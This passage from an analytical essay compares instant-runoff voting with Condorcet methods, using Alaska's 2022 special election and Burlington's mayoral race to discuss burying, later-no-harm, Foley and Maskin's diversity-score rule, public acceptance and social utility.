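Hyman and colleagues argue that such cases are unavoidable in any system that gives supporters of minor candidates a say but denies it to supporters of major ones. When a candidate gains enough votes to become major, the people who cast those votes lose influence. Hyman and colleagues consider this acceptable if a society values core support and freedom of association.

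The same example, however, exposes a problem with the freedom-of-association argument, which excludes Palin's voters from the choice between Peltola and Begich because they support Trump. After the switch, the 53,809 people who still rank Palin first have the same politics as before, but IRV now gives them a say in that choice. The reason is that Palin has fallen one vote behind Begich, which has nothing to do with whom her voters wish to associate with.

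### Strategic voting and untested rules

A better reason to ignore a voter's second choice while their favorite is still in the race is that naming a second choice then cannot hurt the favorite. Theorists call this property *later-no-harm*. *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet* (Dennis 2008) argues that it encourages people to rank candidates fully and honestly. Greg Dennis later became one of Hyman's co-authors.

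Condorcet methods lack this protection. Dennis worries most about *burying*, in which voters dishonestly rank their favorite's main rival last. In the following example, A and B are the strong candidates and C is weak.

| Voters | Honest ranking | If B's voters bury A | If both camps bury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 44 | B, A, C | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, A, B |
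| 5 | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |

On the honest ballots, A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 90 to 10. If B's voters bury A, C appears to beat A by 54 to 46, which creates a cycle. Whether this gets B elected depends on the Condorcet method. Minimax would elect B, whose only defeat is by two votes, while the bottom-two runoff and Baldwin's rule would still elect A.

If A's voters respond by burying B, C appears to beat A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44. Every Condorcet method must then elect C, whom 90 of the 100 voters actually consider the worst candidate. IRV elects A in all three cases. A Condorcet method is therefore guaranteed to elect only the Condorcet winner on the submitted ballots, who may not be the candidate voters really prefer.

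Foley and Maskin reply that IRV rewards dishonesty too. Some of Palin's voters could have elected Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola, by putting him first. For Condorcet elections, Foley and Maskin recommend a backup rule meant to resist burying when preferences are nearly single-peaked. The rule gives each candidate a *diversity score*, the number of different rankings that put that candidate first, counting only rankings used by at least 5 percent of voters. If there is a cycle, the rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest score. Center candidates usually have high scores because their supporters disagree about whom to rank second.

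In Alaska, Begich has a score of 3, and Peltola and Palin have 2 each. Suppose Peltola supporters making up 12 percent of all voters dishonestly moved Begich below Palin on their ballots. This would create a cycle, but it would also raise Peltola's score to 3. Palin would then drop out, and Begich would beat Peltola by 46 percent to 43.

The backup rule keeps voters from gaining by burying, but it does not always protect the real Condorcet winner. In Dennis's example, if only B's voters bury, A and B each have a diversity score of 1 and C has 2. Foley and Maskin break ties by first-place votes, so B drops out, and C beats A by 54 to 46. B's voters have elected their real last choice, but they have hurt A's voters too. If A's voters and B's voters both bury, C is the Condorcet winner on the ballots, so the backup rule never applies.

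Dennis also argues that Condorcet methods encourage bullet voting, or ranking only one candidate. In another of his examples, A loses to each rival by 51 to 49 but has 35 first choices, against 33 for B and 32 for C. If everyone bullet votes, A becomes the Condorcet winner. But IRV would elect A from those ballots too, so the example counts against Condorcet methods only if they cause much more bullet voting than IRV does.

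#### Candidates who avoid taking positions

A candidate might also win under a Condorcet method by saying as little as possible. Dennis imagines two well-known rivals, A and B, who spend the campaign attacking each other while an obscure candidate, C, avoids controversy. Only 3 of 100 voters rank C first, but almost everyone else ranks C second, so C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48. In a real two-person race, C would have to take positions and face scrutiny, and might lose.

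This is a good reason to be careful about equating a comparison on ranked ballots with a two-person election. But rivals who knew that C could win under a Condorcet method would also have a reason to attack C. The description also does not fit Begich, or Andy Montroll in Burlington, who each had more than a fifth of first-choice votes.

#### Too little practical experience

No one knows how often voters would bury candidates in a public Condorcet election. Dennis reported in 2008 that no government used such a method, and Foley and Maskin wrote in 2025 that political elections had rarely used one. They list the seriousness of strategic voting among the questions research has not answered.

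Defenders of IRV therefore object to comparing its record in real elections with theorists' predictions about its replacement. Parties and campaigns would adapt to a new rule, and no one can tell how from ballots cast under IRV. These defenders want private organizations, and then a few cities, to try Condorcet methods before any state adopts one. Foley and Maskin also want experiments, but think states are ready to run them.

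IRV's record of electing Condorcet winners is a reason for caution about replacing it, but it does not show that eliminating a Condorcet winner is right. That record can also change quickly. In November 2008, Dennis wrote that IRV had elected the Condorcet winner in every American election with public ballot data, including those in Burlington. In Burlington's next mayoral election, IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner.

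### Would voters accept a winner from last place?

A Condorcet method would have elected Begich even though he had the fewest first-place votes. Dennis thinks the public would not accept a method that can produce such winners, whether or not that reaction is right. Slatky likewise thinks electing Montroll in Burlington would probably have caused a much louder outcry than Bob Kiss's victory did.

No one has tested this prediction in a real election. The closest experiment, on dividing work, suggests that people can accept such a choice when they see everyone's full rankings and have no stake in the outcome.

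Relying on public acceptance also creates a problem for IRV's supporters. If voting rules were judged by public satisfaction, the survey experiment based on Maine's 2018 race would favor plurality voting over IRV. Most IRV supporters would reply that people can be wrong about who deserved to win, but supporters of Condorcet methods can give the same reply to the argument from public acceptance.

Public acceptance still matters when a society chooses a voting rule, because voters may repeal a rule if they find its results absurd. Foley himself appeals to acceptance when he argues that familiar brackets would make winners seem legitimate. But whether the public would accept Begich as the winner is a different question from whether more voters preferred him to Peltola.

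What voters and officials see also affects how strange a last-place winner looks. For races with three finalists, Foley and Maskin suggest a ballot on which voters choose between the two candidates in each of the three pairs. On election night, the public would see only three two-way results. In Alaska, those results would have shown Begich ahead of both opponents, and no one would have known that he had the fewest first choices. The format becomes unwieldy with more candidates, since four require six comparisons and five require ten.

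### Low social utility is a separate complaint

A candidate with low social utility can win without violating any version of majority rule. Suppose 100 people choose between X and Y and rate each from 0 to 10.

| Voters | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 6 | 5 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total for all 100 voters** | **306** | **745** |

X wins by 51 to 49 under IRV, plurality voting and every Condorcet method, although Y has more than twice the total utility. Majority rule depends on how many people prefer each candidate, while total utility also depends on how much they care. Because there are only two candidates, IRV elects the one most voters prefer, so critics who object to X's victory are objecting to majority rule itself.

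The two complaints can also apply to the same election. In both versions of the 100-voter center squeeze, a majority preferred C to the winner, L, but L had the lowest social utility only in the version that placed L further from the center.

#### The problem of comparing intensity

The ratings of X and Y can be added only if a point represents the same benefit for everyone. Suppose the 51 people who prefer X use the scale cautiously, and each of their points represents ten times as much benefit as a point from the other 49. On the other voters' scale, their ratings of X and Y become 60 and 50, and X now has the higher total, 3,060 to 3,040. Every voter still ranks the candidates the same way and would take the same risks to get the one they prefer, so we can't tell from their choices which set of numbers is right.

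One way around the problem is to give every voter the same range, with 1 for their favorite and 0 for their last choice. With two candidates, the totals are then 51 for X and 49 for Y, so adding up utilities gives the same result as counting votes. This treats everyone's stakes as equal, which is a moral choice. Tideman (2023), in *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms*, notes that the proposals he compares all treat voters the same. But equal treatment could mean either one vote each or more weight for people with more at stake.

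Rankings are a poor measure of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Foley and Maskin see it as an advantage of the Borda count that it takes some account of intensity, but it does so by treating each step down a ballot as equally important. First choices are no more reliable, because they show only whom voters like best, and a voter may care very little about the difference between the top two. A column published by the American Mathematical Society nevertheless describes Begich as having broad support but lacking intensity of first-choice preference.

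#### Least disliked or most liked?

Slatky's objection that the least disliked candidate need not be the most liked is about how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. In the center squeeze example, L had 36 first choices, R had 38 and C had 26. Suppose all of L's and R's supporters ranked C second, and give each voter's favorite a value of 1 and their last choice 0. The same ballots are then consistent with different totals. If L's and R's supporters all value C at more than about 0.35, C has the highest total, however C's own supporters value the other two. If L's and R's supporters all value C at less than about 0.14, L has a higher total than C.

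These values also reflect how voters feel about risk. Someone who values C at 0.4 would prefer a coin toss between their favorite and their last choice to the certainty of C. If all 74 supporters of L and R felt that way, a large majority would prefer a coin toss between L and R to electing C, the Condorcet winner. This gives some support to Slatky's argument that committed voters may want a chance of winning more than a guaranteed compromise.

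But unlike a coin toss, an IRV count is certain to elect L once voters have cast these ballots, and R's 38 supporters get their last choice. They and C's 26 supporters all preferred C to L, which makes 64 of the 100 voters.
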